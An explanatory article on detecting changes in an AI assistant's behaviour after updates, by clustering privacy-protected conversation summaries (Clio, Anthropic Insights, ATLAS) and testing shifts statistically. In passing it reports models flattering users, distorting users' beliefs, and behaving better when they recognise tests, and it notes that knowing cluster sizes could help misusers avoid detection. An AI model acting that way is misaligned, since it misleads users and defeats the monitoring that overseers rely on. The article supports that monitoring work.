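# Clustering real conversations to find changes in a model's behaviour after an update

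## Why developers compare real conversations before and after an update

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and, with further training, how to answer requests. Both companies update their assistants several times a year. An update meant to improve one thing can change others, and one way to find out what changed is to compare real conversations from before and after the update. There are too many conversations for staff to read, and many users would object if they tried. Some developers therefore have a language model write a short description of each conversation. Software then groups similar descriptions, and staff study the groups. The best documented system of this kind is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024) and Anthropic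 renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### What an update changes

An update can replace the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what it writes. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year. Each combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately, and changes that look harmless on their own can cause problems when combined.

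A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Developers begin every conversation with a system prompt, instructions that users normally do not see, and adding one line to it can be enough to change the behaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line telling its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the line four days later, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one test, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

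The serving software, which passes each request to a machine and picks the words of the answer from the probabilities that the model computes, can also affect the answers. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer conversations, and the answers got worse, as Anthropic recounted in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Users don't see the difference between these kinds of change, so "update" has to cover all of them. Faults in serving software are especially hard to study with a before-and-after comparison because they are unplanned, so nobody knows which day to compare around.

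### Why tests before release miss some changes

Developers test their models before releasing them. In 2025, OpenAI routinely used fixed sets of questions, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. These tests catch many problems. When OpenAI changed the model behind free ChatGPT on 29 October 2026, the new model made more factual errors than the previous version on all six measures in the company's own tests, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

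Pre-release assessments "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin and colleagues put it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The update had gone through all the usual pre-release assessments, but none tested specifically for flattery.

Test sets are also often too small to reveal rare faults. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day. If a fault appears in a share p of answers, the chance that a test of n questions shows it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in one answer out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of showing it, while an assistant that gives a million answers a day would produce it about a hundred times daily. Even 10% is an optimistic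 estimate, because the formula assumes that the test questions resemble what people really ask.

Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and may behave better when they recognise a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 label transcripts as tests or real use, the model labelled nearly all those from conventional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), which reports this result, describes a way around several of these problems. Before a release, the company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Across 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, the median prediction from these answers differed from the real rate after release by a factor of 1.5.

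This is probably the best argument that developers need not wait for release to see what has changed, but some work remains after release. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The new model writes only one answer per conversation, so the method cannot show how the exchange would have continued. The requests were also written to the old model, and people may ask the new one for different things. OpenAI repeated the measurements on live traffic after release to check its forecasts.

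User complaints can be a poor guide to changes in a model's behaviour. Users did notice the faults of August 2025, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. Some changes may even please the people they harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked in Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion of persecution. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of approving ratings than average. A developer who relied on ratings would mistake a rise in such conversations for an improvement.

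### Behaviour shift and usage shift

A behaviour shift is a change in how a model responds to the same kinds of request. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a weekly sales report might now get three lines instead of a page. A usage shift is a change in who uses the model or what they ask of it. During exam season, for instance, more students ask for help with chemistry problems, although the model answers them the same way as before.

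A behaviour shift and a usage shift are easy to confuse in an overall figure such as the refusal rate. Let w be the share of conversations that fall into one type of request and r the rate at which the model refuses that type. The overall refusal rate is the sum of w × r over all types. A behaviour shift changes the values of r, a usage shift changes the values of w, and either one changes the overall rate. As an invented example, suppose all requests are either programming or medical, and a model refuses 2% of the programming requests and 10% of the medical ones. If medical requests grow from a tenth of the traffic to three tenths, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4% even though the model has not changed.

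Real cases are harder to interpret because an update can change both how a model behaves and how people use it. A model that has become better at programming attracts programmers, and existing users learn what it can now do. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they studied conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, particularly after May 2025, at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They could not tell from the data whether the new models caused the increase, different people had begun to send feedback, or users had come to trust AI more.

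### Private, and too many to read

A fixed set of questions rules out usage shift but shows nothing about behaviour the questions don't cover. Real conversations include the problems users met, as often as they met them, even problems nobody had imagined. They also contain private material such as medical histories, marital quarrels and unannounced business plans. Tamkin and colleagues add that reviewing conversations by hand is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material, and that users send millions of messages a day. At two minutes each, a million conversations would take one person about eighteen years of full-time work.

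During the bugs of August 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited how and when engineers could open users' conversations, particularly those that users had not reported. Anthropic later acknowledged that these limits had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Public collections of conversations can partly replace a developer's own traffic. The best known is WildChat, whose contributors agreed to share their chats. When OpenAI used it instead of its own recent traffic to predict how often new models would misbehave, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions with that error are still useful to an outsider with no other data. But people who volunteer their chats may leave out the sensitive ones, as OpenAI noted in a companion post, and the way people use models has changed since WildChat's contributors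 shared theirs.

Developers can instead have a model read the private conversations, and there is some evidence that a model can detect differences between versions from the text alone. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had OpenAI's models search conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, judge whether the assistant had done something wrong, and group the findings. The groups matched known differences: GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. Recovering known differences is a sanity check, and finding an unknown one is harder.

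### From conversations to clusters

Grouping conversations by computer requires a measure of how similar two texts are. One such measure is the distance between their embeddings. A trained model represents each text as a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A request to fix a Python script is close to a request to debug a web page and far from a request for a soup recipe.

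A cluster is a group of conversations whose descriptions have similar embeddings. Clio forms its clusters with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The analyst doesn't have to name the topics in advance, which makes the method useful for finding unexpected ones. But k-means assigns every conversation to a group, so one that resembles nothing else still joins the nearest group. Tamkin and colleagues list poor grouping of rare topics among Clio's weaknesses.

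Small clusters can threaten privacy. A description of three conversations about an unusual illness in one village can come close to identifying the people involved, even if it leaves out their names. Systems like Clio therefore discard any cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. They count accounts separately because one person can hold hundreds of conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) explains that this is meant to avoid exposing low-frequency topics that might be specific to individuals. The same filter can also remove evidence of a new fault that has so far affected only a handful of people.

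After Anthropic launched a feature in October 2024 that let Claude operate a computer, it used Clio to look for problems. It ran this search under safety rules that drop the minimum group sizes and restrict the results to a small number of authorised staff.

### Three kinds of change

How much a minimum group size costs depends on how a change is spread over the conversations.

Some updates change many answers slightly. After the October 2026 update to free ChatGPT, the average answer to one set of health questions shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, about 12%, in figures reported by Infobae. No single answer would seem odd to a reader. But an average over 100,000 conversations varies very little by chance, so a drop of that size would be obvious in real traffic if developers recorded length. Clusters formed by topic would look the same before and after the update.

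Other changes are rare and severe. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which would still affect many people if the assistant is popular. They could count these cases because they had defined the pattern beforehand and had a model rate conversations for it. Rare faults also vary widely in frequency. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about fifty cases of a fault that occurs in one conversation in 2,000, but most probably none of a fault that occurs in one in a million.

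A change can also be confined to a small group of users, for whom it may be both common and serious. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent in those responses as in others. More harmful changes can be concentrated in the same way. If an update raised refusals from 5% to 25% for the 1% of users who write in a particular language, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which an analyst could easily dismiss as noise. Splitting the data by language would reveal the fivefold increase.

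A comparison that protects users' privacy may not find all three of these kinds of change. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is "not useful" for rare patterns such as a single example of extreme misuse. A fault in a model is more likely to be found than one person's misuse, because it tends to recur among unrelated users. If a fault occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, a sample of a million holds about a hundred instances, possibly from as many accounts. That is enough to meet a minimum cluster size of, say, fifty, but only if the instances fall in the same cluster. Conversations about tax, poetry and back pain will ordinarily fall in different clusters, even when they show the same fault.

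## How conversations are turned into clusters

How the system describes conversations mostly determines whether those that share a fault end up in the same cluster. In Clio, each description is a language model's answer to a fixed question, such as what the user asked for. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the prompts and settings, and illustrated the process with conversations from WildChat. In one, a user typed "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user wanted to use less of the graphics processor (GPU) while giving a language model extra training.

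### Drawing the sample

A Clio run starts with a random sample of conversations. The analyst can filter the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and keeping only those that get a yes. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic kept conversations that related even loosely to US politics or voting. Filtering helps with subjects that would rarely appear in an ordinary sample.

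There are two ways to draw the sample. The simpler one is to pick conversations with equal probability, as Anthropic did for its overview of a million Claude conversations from October 2024. The other is to pick individual answers by the model, keep only the latest one picked from each conversation, and cut the transcript off after it. Anthropic used this method to compare 2.28 million conversations across languages.

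Sampling individual answers favours long conversations. If the system picks each answer with a small probability f, a conversation with m answers enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ, which is roughly f × m. A conversation with 20 answers is about twenty times as likely to be included as one with a single answer.

The choice between sampling conversations and sampling answers matters after an update because some faults appear mainly in long conversations. Suppose one conversation in ten has 20 answers and the rest have one, and a new model loses track of its instructions in half of the long ones. If the analyst picks conversations, 5% of the sample contains the fault. If the analyst picks answers, about a third of the sample comes from conversations with the fault, although some of those transcripts will end before it happens. Both figures are correct, but they measure different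 things, so an analyst who switched methods between two periods would see a large change where there was none.

### Asking a question about each conversation

Clio extracts several facets from each conversation. An ordinary program can count the turns, but most facets need a model. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, extracted these by reading the transcript and answering one question at a time. The standard "request" facet asks "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model had to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names and other identifying details. It also had to answer in English, so the same tax question asked in Japanese and in Spanish can land in one cluster. The language of the conversation is a separate facet.

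For the WildChat conversation, the model answered that the user wanted code or advice for reducing GPU use during fine-tuning, the usual term for such extra training. The answer states the request clearly, without the original's broken grammar. It doesn't include what the assistant advised or whether the advice worked.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, of which $45 went on extracting a single facet. Reading the transcripts and the instructions accounted for $32.50 of that $45. A second question with a one-word answer would therefore have added about $33, because the model would have had to read everything again. The models in that estimate are now old, so it is useful mainly as a sign that cost was not a serious obstacle even then.

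### Grouping and naming the answers

The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the lists. The number of groups, k, grows with the sample and can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because someone planning coordinated misuse could use them to work out how much activity they could carry out without forming a separate cluster. The cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, which is a rough guide to cluster size.

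Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked "surprisingly well", even though conversations do not fall into neatly separated groups. The boundaries between clusters are therefore partly arbitrary. With slightly different cluster centres, k-means might have put the question about GPU use in a cluster about computer hardware.

After discarding the clusters that are too small, Clio has a stronger model, which in 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, name the rest. The model received 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it closest to the cluster's centre. It wrote a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fitted the first set but not the second. Without the outside examples, a dozen neighbouring clusters might all be called "Help with programming". The WildChat question ended up in a cluster named "Provide technical guidance on large language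 model development and implementation".

A name based on 50 summaries can easily miss a small subgroup. If 2% of the conversations in a large cluster share an unusual trait, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. Even then, the name would probably not mention the trait, because the model is prompted for a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two. Finally, the privacy auditor removes any cluster whose name or description is too specific.

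### The hierarchy and the display over time

A list of several thousand clusters is hard to navigate, so Clio arranges them in levels. It first embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40, since the whole list might be too long for Claude to read at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats these steps for each further level.

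The number of categories shrinks by about the same factor at every level. With L levels, this factor is (number at the top ÷ number at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1)). For example, going from 1,000 clusters to 10 categories in three levels gives a factor of one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

The cluster with the GPU question went into "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", which went into the top category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That category also contained a request for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Categories this broad are useful for navigating the clusters, but few updates would visibly change their size.

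Analysts see the clusters as a tree or as a map on which similar conversations lie close together. When they select a cluster, a sidebar shows how its conversations divide by other facets, such as language or length, and how these proportions have changed over time. They can also colour the map by growth rate or by the share of conversations that the assistant refused. An analyst could use this display to see whether refusals jumped in one cluster in the week of an update, but it can only show facets that somebody has chosen to extract.

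### Questions about the user and questions about the model

The standard request facet describes what the user wanted. If an update made the assistant give bad advice on saving GPU memory, or refuse to help at all, the user's request would be the same, so the summary would barely change and the conversation would go into the same cluster as before. A run based on this facet can therefore miss a behaviour shift completely, though it can reveal a usage shift.

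The summaries do contain some information about the model's behaviour. The summary of the philosophical request lists "time, money, rights, beauty" and other examples, none of which the user had mentioned, so they presumably came from the assistant's answer. The extraction prompt also contains three sample answers, two of which mention how the conversation went: one user needed several attempts to get the right advice about a dishwasher, and another asked how to make anthrax and was refused. But an analyst can't rely on such details, because the question doesn't cover them and the model writing the summary may leave them out.

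To find a behaviour shift, the analyst has to ask what the assistant did, such as whether it refused, flattered the user, made an error or changed its tone. The model that extracts the facets can try to answer these questions because it reads both sides of the conversation. In a 2025 study of 4.46 million conversations, Anthropic used separate prompts for pushback, referral and sentiment. Researchers who use the system today can ask whether the assistant pushed back at any point, or how often it corrected itself.

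Clustering the answers can bring together conversations about tax, poetry and back pain that show the same fault. Another option is to keep the topic clusters and calculate how often each answer occurs in each one. This gives w, a cluster's share of all conversations, and r, the refusal rate within it, which are the two parts of the formula for the overall refusal rate. A change in r suggests a behaviour shift if the cluster still contains the same kinds of request.

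Questions about behaviour are harder to write well than questions about topics. If a model has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) therefore recommends including an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to pick out the conversations with a problem. It also warns that cluster names tend to be exaggerated. For example, a name may refer to "uncritical sycophancy" when the assistant merely agreed with a user. This is partly because the naming prompt encourages the model to describe harmful behaviour explicitly.

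The wording of a question matters too, and mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company's own staff rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. Outside researchers could not do this, because every new set of results would have needed a privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one question from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had distorted them.

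As with tests before release, someone also has to think of a particular fault before asking about it. A more open question, such as "What, if anything, went wrong in the assistant's answers?", might catch faults that nobody had listed, but the answers would probably be less consistent than a yes or no.

### How accurate the steps are

To check Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had people review the output of each step. The reviewers read 200 conversations with their summaries, half random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety software. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors came from long conversations about several things, where the summary left out some of the requests. Since the reviewers read only 100 random conversations, the true accuracy for ordinary traffic could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%.

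They also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a cluster about business case studies included a request to analyse a stock. Cluster names were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from flagged ones.

For the second check, the team ran the whole process on invented conversations whose topics were known. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude divided these into narrower subjects, wrote requests in 15 languages, and continued each conversation as if a real user had sent the request. Clio summarised and clustered the resulting 19,476 conversations without access to the categories. The team then supplied the list of 20, and Clio assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. This put 94%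 of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

On a second set of 19,488 conversations about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest this happened because Claude tends to be evasive about such subjects, which affected both the test conversations and the summaries, and because some of the 18 categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, overlapped.

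The 94% result is good evidence that Clio can recover broad topics, but the test was easier than real use because Clio was given the correct categories. An analyst looking for unexpected patterns wouldn't have that list. When the team let Clio invent its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology. The categories in the test also averaged almost a thousand conversations each, so the result is weak evidence that Clio can recover rare topics.

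These tests measured how well Clio sorted topics within one dataset, not whether it can detect a change. If a topic grew from 1.0% to 1.2% of traffic, the change would be far smaller than the 6% of conversations that ended up in the wrong category. It might still be visible if the errors stayed the same from one period to the next, but nobody tested that. Anthropic also warns against citing the published figures for questions about the model's behaviour, because the 2024 paper did not check those facets.

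In a 2024 test that went beyond topics, Claude rated the same 200 conversations as human reviewers, scoring each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The two rankings agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each score covered the whole conversation, so a user's dangerous request can lead to a high score even if the assistant refuses correctly.

### Free clusters and predefined labels

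Instead of clustering, researchers can write a list of labels beforehand and have a model choose one for each conversation or message. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A model labelled single messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no person had to read them. The researchers compared the labels with human judgements on WildChat messages. Their most detailed list had 333 categories, adapted from an official American list of work activities. Three much broader topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) covered nearly 80% of conversations.

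Predefined labels make it easier to compare two periods, because "writing" can keep the same definition in both. People can also check the labels against their own judgement, which is hard with clusters that did not exist before the run. But a predefined list contains only what the people who wrote it expected, so a list of work activities would not have had a category for goblins.

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods to study 14.65 million interactions with Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Software first removed personal details. A model then separated work from other uses and summarised each interaction. A tool called OCTO grouped the summaries into 550,407 clusters, averaging about 27 interactions each. A model then assigned the clusters to categories from official American lists of occupations, work tasks and everyday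 activities.

Where Clio uses k-means, OCTO links summaries whose embeddings are similar and repeatedly merges each one with its closest neighbours. To save time, it gives each embedding a short code that similar embeddings are likely to share, and compares only those with the same code. The analyst sets a target cluster size and a minimum similarity for merging, and the number of clusters follows from these. The difference from Clio probably matters most for unusual conversations, which k-means has to put in some cluster, where they may go unnoticed. OCTO can leave them outside the larger clusters, but Google then discards them, because a cluster needs at least ten users.

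To assign a cluster to an official list, the model picks one of the broadest categories, then chooses among the narrower categories inside it, so an early mistake carries through to the final label. In tests on invented data, this worked poorly for the list of occupations, which has 1,016 job titles, so the team replaced its upper levels with 34 groups of their own. They also shuffled the options each time, because models tend to favour options in certain positions. Labelling half a million clusters takes much less work than labelling 14.65 million interactions, but every interaction gets its cluster's label, even if it does not belong in that cluster.

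The ChatGPT study and ATLAS both set out to describe how people use AI, and their topic labels miss the same thing as Clio's request facet. ATLAS also leaves out requests that produced no answer, for example because they broke Google's usage policies. If an update made the software block twice as many harmless requests, the additional blocked requests would disappear from the data. A developer using such a system to check an update would have to keep blocked requests in the data.

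### The system in 2026

Anthropic Insights works much as Clio did in 2024, but it combines clusters with predefined labels. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. The system clusters the open-ended answers and counts those that are numbers or choices from a list. It also merges some clusters that would be too small to keep, so a single cluster can contain unrelated activities.

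Anthropic advises researchers to use predefined categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. This is because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which can split one topic across several clusters. A cluster may therefore grow by a fifth between runs without the behaviour becoming more common.

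Each conversation belongs to only one cluster for each question. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered several topics. If the model behaves differently in the second half of such a conversation, a cluster based on the first topic may not show the difference.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each with about 250,000 conversations. One group, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much time programmers save with Claude Code. Anthropic chose a sampling period that included the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared this with the time it actually took. Anthropic reported in August that the first results suggest newer models save more time, though METR has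 not finished its analysis. In a check that the 2024 accuracy tests could not have provided, Claude's estimates correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study.

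## How to compare clusters from two periods

Two separate runs of Clio give different clusters even when neither the users nor the model has changed. If an analyst checks an update by running Clio separately on the week before and the week after, clusters that have grown, shrunk or appeared may therefore not reflect a real change.

### Why two separate runs do not match

K-means starts from randomly placed centres and can settle on clusters that are not the best possible, so different starting points can give different clusters. K-means++ spreads out the starting centres by favouring points far from those already chosen. According to *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017), this makes results more consistent but not identical. Analysts can also fix the random numbers so that the same data always give the same clusters, but the clusters may still differ in a second week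 because the conversations are different.

The number of clusters, k, also affects how much the clusters vary from one sample to another. In an example from von Luxburg's *Clustering Stability* (2010), the data form four separate groups, arranged like the corners of a square. With k = 2, the algorithm sometimes splits the square horizontally and sometimes vertically. With k = 5, it has to split one of the four groups, and which one depends on the sample. With k = 4, it finds the same clusters almost every time.

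Conversations have no natural number of groups, so some cluster boundaries will probably move in every run. Clio also creates more clusters for larger samples, so a larger second sample can give narrower clusters.

Estimates differ on how much clusters change between runs. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that repeated runs of standard text-clustering software often scored only about 0.72 for agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The paper proposes a rival method, so its tests may not show the standard software at its best. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, grouped 30,000 Twitter biographies with a related algorithm and found the results fairly robust to the random starting point. But they used at most 20 clusters, whereas Clio can use thousands.

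The names also change, because each is based on a random sample of summaries and the naming model's settings make the wording partly random. "Debug Python scripts" might become "Fix errors in Python code" a week later, and an analyst searching for new names would find hundreds. The privacy auditor rates these names and descriptions, so a group could even disappear from the results because its second name happened to be more specific.

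### Three ways to align the clusters

The simplest remedy is to cluster both periods together. The analyst pools the summaries from the two weeks, runs k-means once and counts how many conversations in each cluster came from each week. Both weeks then share the same cluster boundaries and names, and a topic that exists only in the second week can still get its own cluster. The two samples should be about the same size, or the larger one will determine most of the boundaries. The developer has to keep the old summaries, though, and adding a third week means clustering everything again, which changes the figures for the first two.

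Another remedy is to keep the centres from the first period and assign each new conversation to the nearest one. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) did this with staff at a state transportation department, surveyed before and after a trial of generative AI. It grouped the staff by their first answers, assigned their second answers to the same centres, and counted how many people had moved to another group. This method works for any number of later periods and doesn't require the old data. However, new topics have no centre, so if an update let the assistant edit photographs, requests for edits would be scattered among old clusters about design, file formats and holidays.

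An analyst can check whether old clusters still fit new conversations by measuring how far each conversation lies from its nearest cluster centre. If the average distance rises, the old clusters no longer fit and it is time to make new ones. The analyst can also revise the clusters gradually. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes a system that splits and merges its clusters over time. When two centres are very similar, a language model decides whether to merge their clusters, and after each split it writes a short description of how the new clusters differ. These descriptions help an analyst avoid mistaking a split for a sudden drop in traffic.

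The third remedy is to cluster each week separately and then match the clusters. One way is to label every conversation from both weeks twice, once with the nearest cluster centre from each run. The software then pairs old and new clusters so that as few conversations as possible have mismatched labels. Von Luxburg calls the share of conversations that are still mismatched the minimal matching distance.

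Clusters can still be unstable after matching. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) ran k-means from 50 random starting points on records of language models' reasoning and matched the results to an original run. Even with only four clusters, the one that held most of one model's records matched the original in just 42 of the 50 runs.

A strict one-to-one pairing also cannot represent a cluster that has split in two. *X-BCD* (2026), which tracks people's routines through sensors in their homes, instead links all clusters whose similarity passes a threshold and examines the pattern of links. But the result depends on the threshold. Even well-matched clusters have slightly different boundaries, so part of any change in size comes from that difference. Matching is therefore the weakest of the three remedies for measuring change, though it may be the only one available if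 the developer has deleted the old summaries and kept only the cluster centres or names.

For a single update, clustering both weeks together is usually best. Fixed centres suit weekly monitoring, with an occasional pooled run to look for new topics.

All three remedies rely on the same model having summarised both weeks with the same instructions. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models to improve its safeguards. A new summarising model may describe the same requests differently, which would shift many embeddings at once. The developer can either keep the old summarising model until the comparison is finished or have the new one summarise both weeks.

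### One number for all clusters

The monitoring company Fiddler was using fixed cluster centres before Clio existed. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes its system, which had then been running for 18 months. The system clustered the embeddings of a baseline set of texts with k-means, assigned each later text to the nearest centre, and compared each cluster's share of the baseline texts with its share of the later ones.

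The comparison produced a single number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let p be a cluster's share in the baseline, q its share in the later period, and m the average of the two. The divergence is the sum of ½ p log(p/m) + ½ q log(q/m) over all clusters. It is 0 if every cluster has the same share in both periods and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the two periods have no clusters in common.

In one deployment, the system monitored searches on an online design platform. For two and a half months, it compared each day's searches, 1.3 million in total, with a baseline of 500,000. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English searches. The cause was a change in how the platform's software processed such searches.

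This is a good example of finding an unplanned change without knowing what to look for. But the change was large enough to show in the overall divergence, and many changes after a model update would not be. If one cluster doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic and the rest shrank slightly, the divergence would be only about 0.0001. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) suggests making new clusters when the divergence passes 0.05, hundreds of times higher.

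Gupta and colleagues also found that using more than about six to ten clusters brought little improvement. But they tested very large changes, such as a sample in which 60% of the texts came from one broad subject. Finding a change in one kind of tax question takes far more clusters, and the analyst has to examine them individually.

### A cluster's share and the rate inside it

The Fiddler system measured each cluster's share of traffic, w, but not the rate of a behaviour inside it, r. It would have missed a rise in refusals in a cluster whose share stayed the same, so it makes sense to set separate alarms for w and r. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes the divergence threshold for the shares and a separate test for each cluster's quality. The quality test compares the hypothesis that a cluster had one level of quality throughout with the hypothesis that it had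 a different level in each period, and raises an alarm when the data favour a difference by more than ten to one. Nobody has yet checked how often these alarms would be false on real traffic.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) points out that comparing rates inside a cluster assumes its requests are interchangeable. A cluster can keep its size and name while its requests become riskier, which would raise the refusal rate without any change in the model. *X-BCD* therefore also measures how far a cluster's centre has moved and how spread out its members have become.

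### Testing one cluster

Suppose that the model refused 80 of 2,000 conversations in a cluster before an update and 140 of 2,000 after it. The rate rose from 4% to 7%, but some difference would appear by chance even if nothing had changed. The two-proportion test compares the observed difference with the difference that chance usually produces:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of conversations, and p is the rate in both periods combined, which is 220 out of 4,000, or 5.5%. The denominator, called the standard error, is about 0.0072. Dividing the difference of 0.03 by the standard error gives a z of about 4.2.

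If nothing had changed, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. A z as large as 4.2 would occur about three times in 100,000. This probability is called the p-value.

The result depends heavily on the size of the cluster. With 100 conversations in each period instead of 2,000, the same rise from 4% to 7% would give a z of 0.9, which is well within chance. Narrow clusters make it easier to locate a change but harder to confirm it, because they contain fewer conversations.

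### Testing thousands of clusters

An analyst who wants to find unexpected changes has to test every cluster. With 5,000 clusters and a 5% significance level, about 250 would appear to have changed even if none had. Following up 250 false leads is hard, especially when staff can't read the conversations.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 5,000 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.001%, which requires a z of about 4.4. The rise from 80 to 140 refusals has a z of 4.2, so it would not be significant. Testing ten behaviours in each cluster would bring the total to 50,000 tests and raise the required z to about 4.9.

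Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, which is stricter than most searches need. An analyst who follows up 40 changes can usually accept that two of them are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows for this by controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the reported changes. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With N tests and a tolerated share q, the limit for the i-th smallest p-value is i × q/N. The analyst finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that change and all those ranked before it.

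With 5,000 tests and q at 5%, the limit is 0.00001 for the smallest p-value, 0.00002 for the next, and so on. The p-value for the rise in refusals is about 0.000032, which is below the fourth limit of 0.00004, so the analyst would report the rise if at least three other clusters had smaller p-values. This makes the method useful for updates that affect many clusters. If only one cluster has changed, its limit is ordinarily the same as under Bonferroni, so the method is no better at finding a fault confined to a single topic.

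A second sample can help in that case. The analyst uses the first week after the update to pick the 20 most suspicious clusters, then tests only those on conversations from the following week. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is a z of only about 3.0. If the refusal rate is still 7%, a new sample of the same size should usually exceed it. Waiting for the second sample delays the result by a week, during which a harmful fault would continue.

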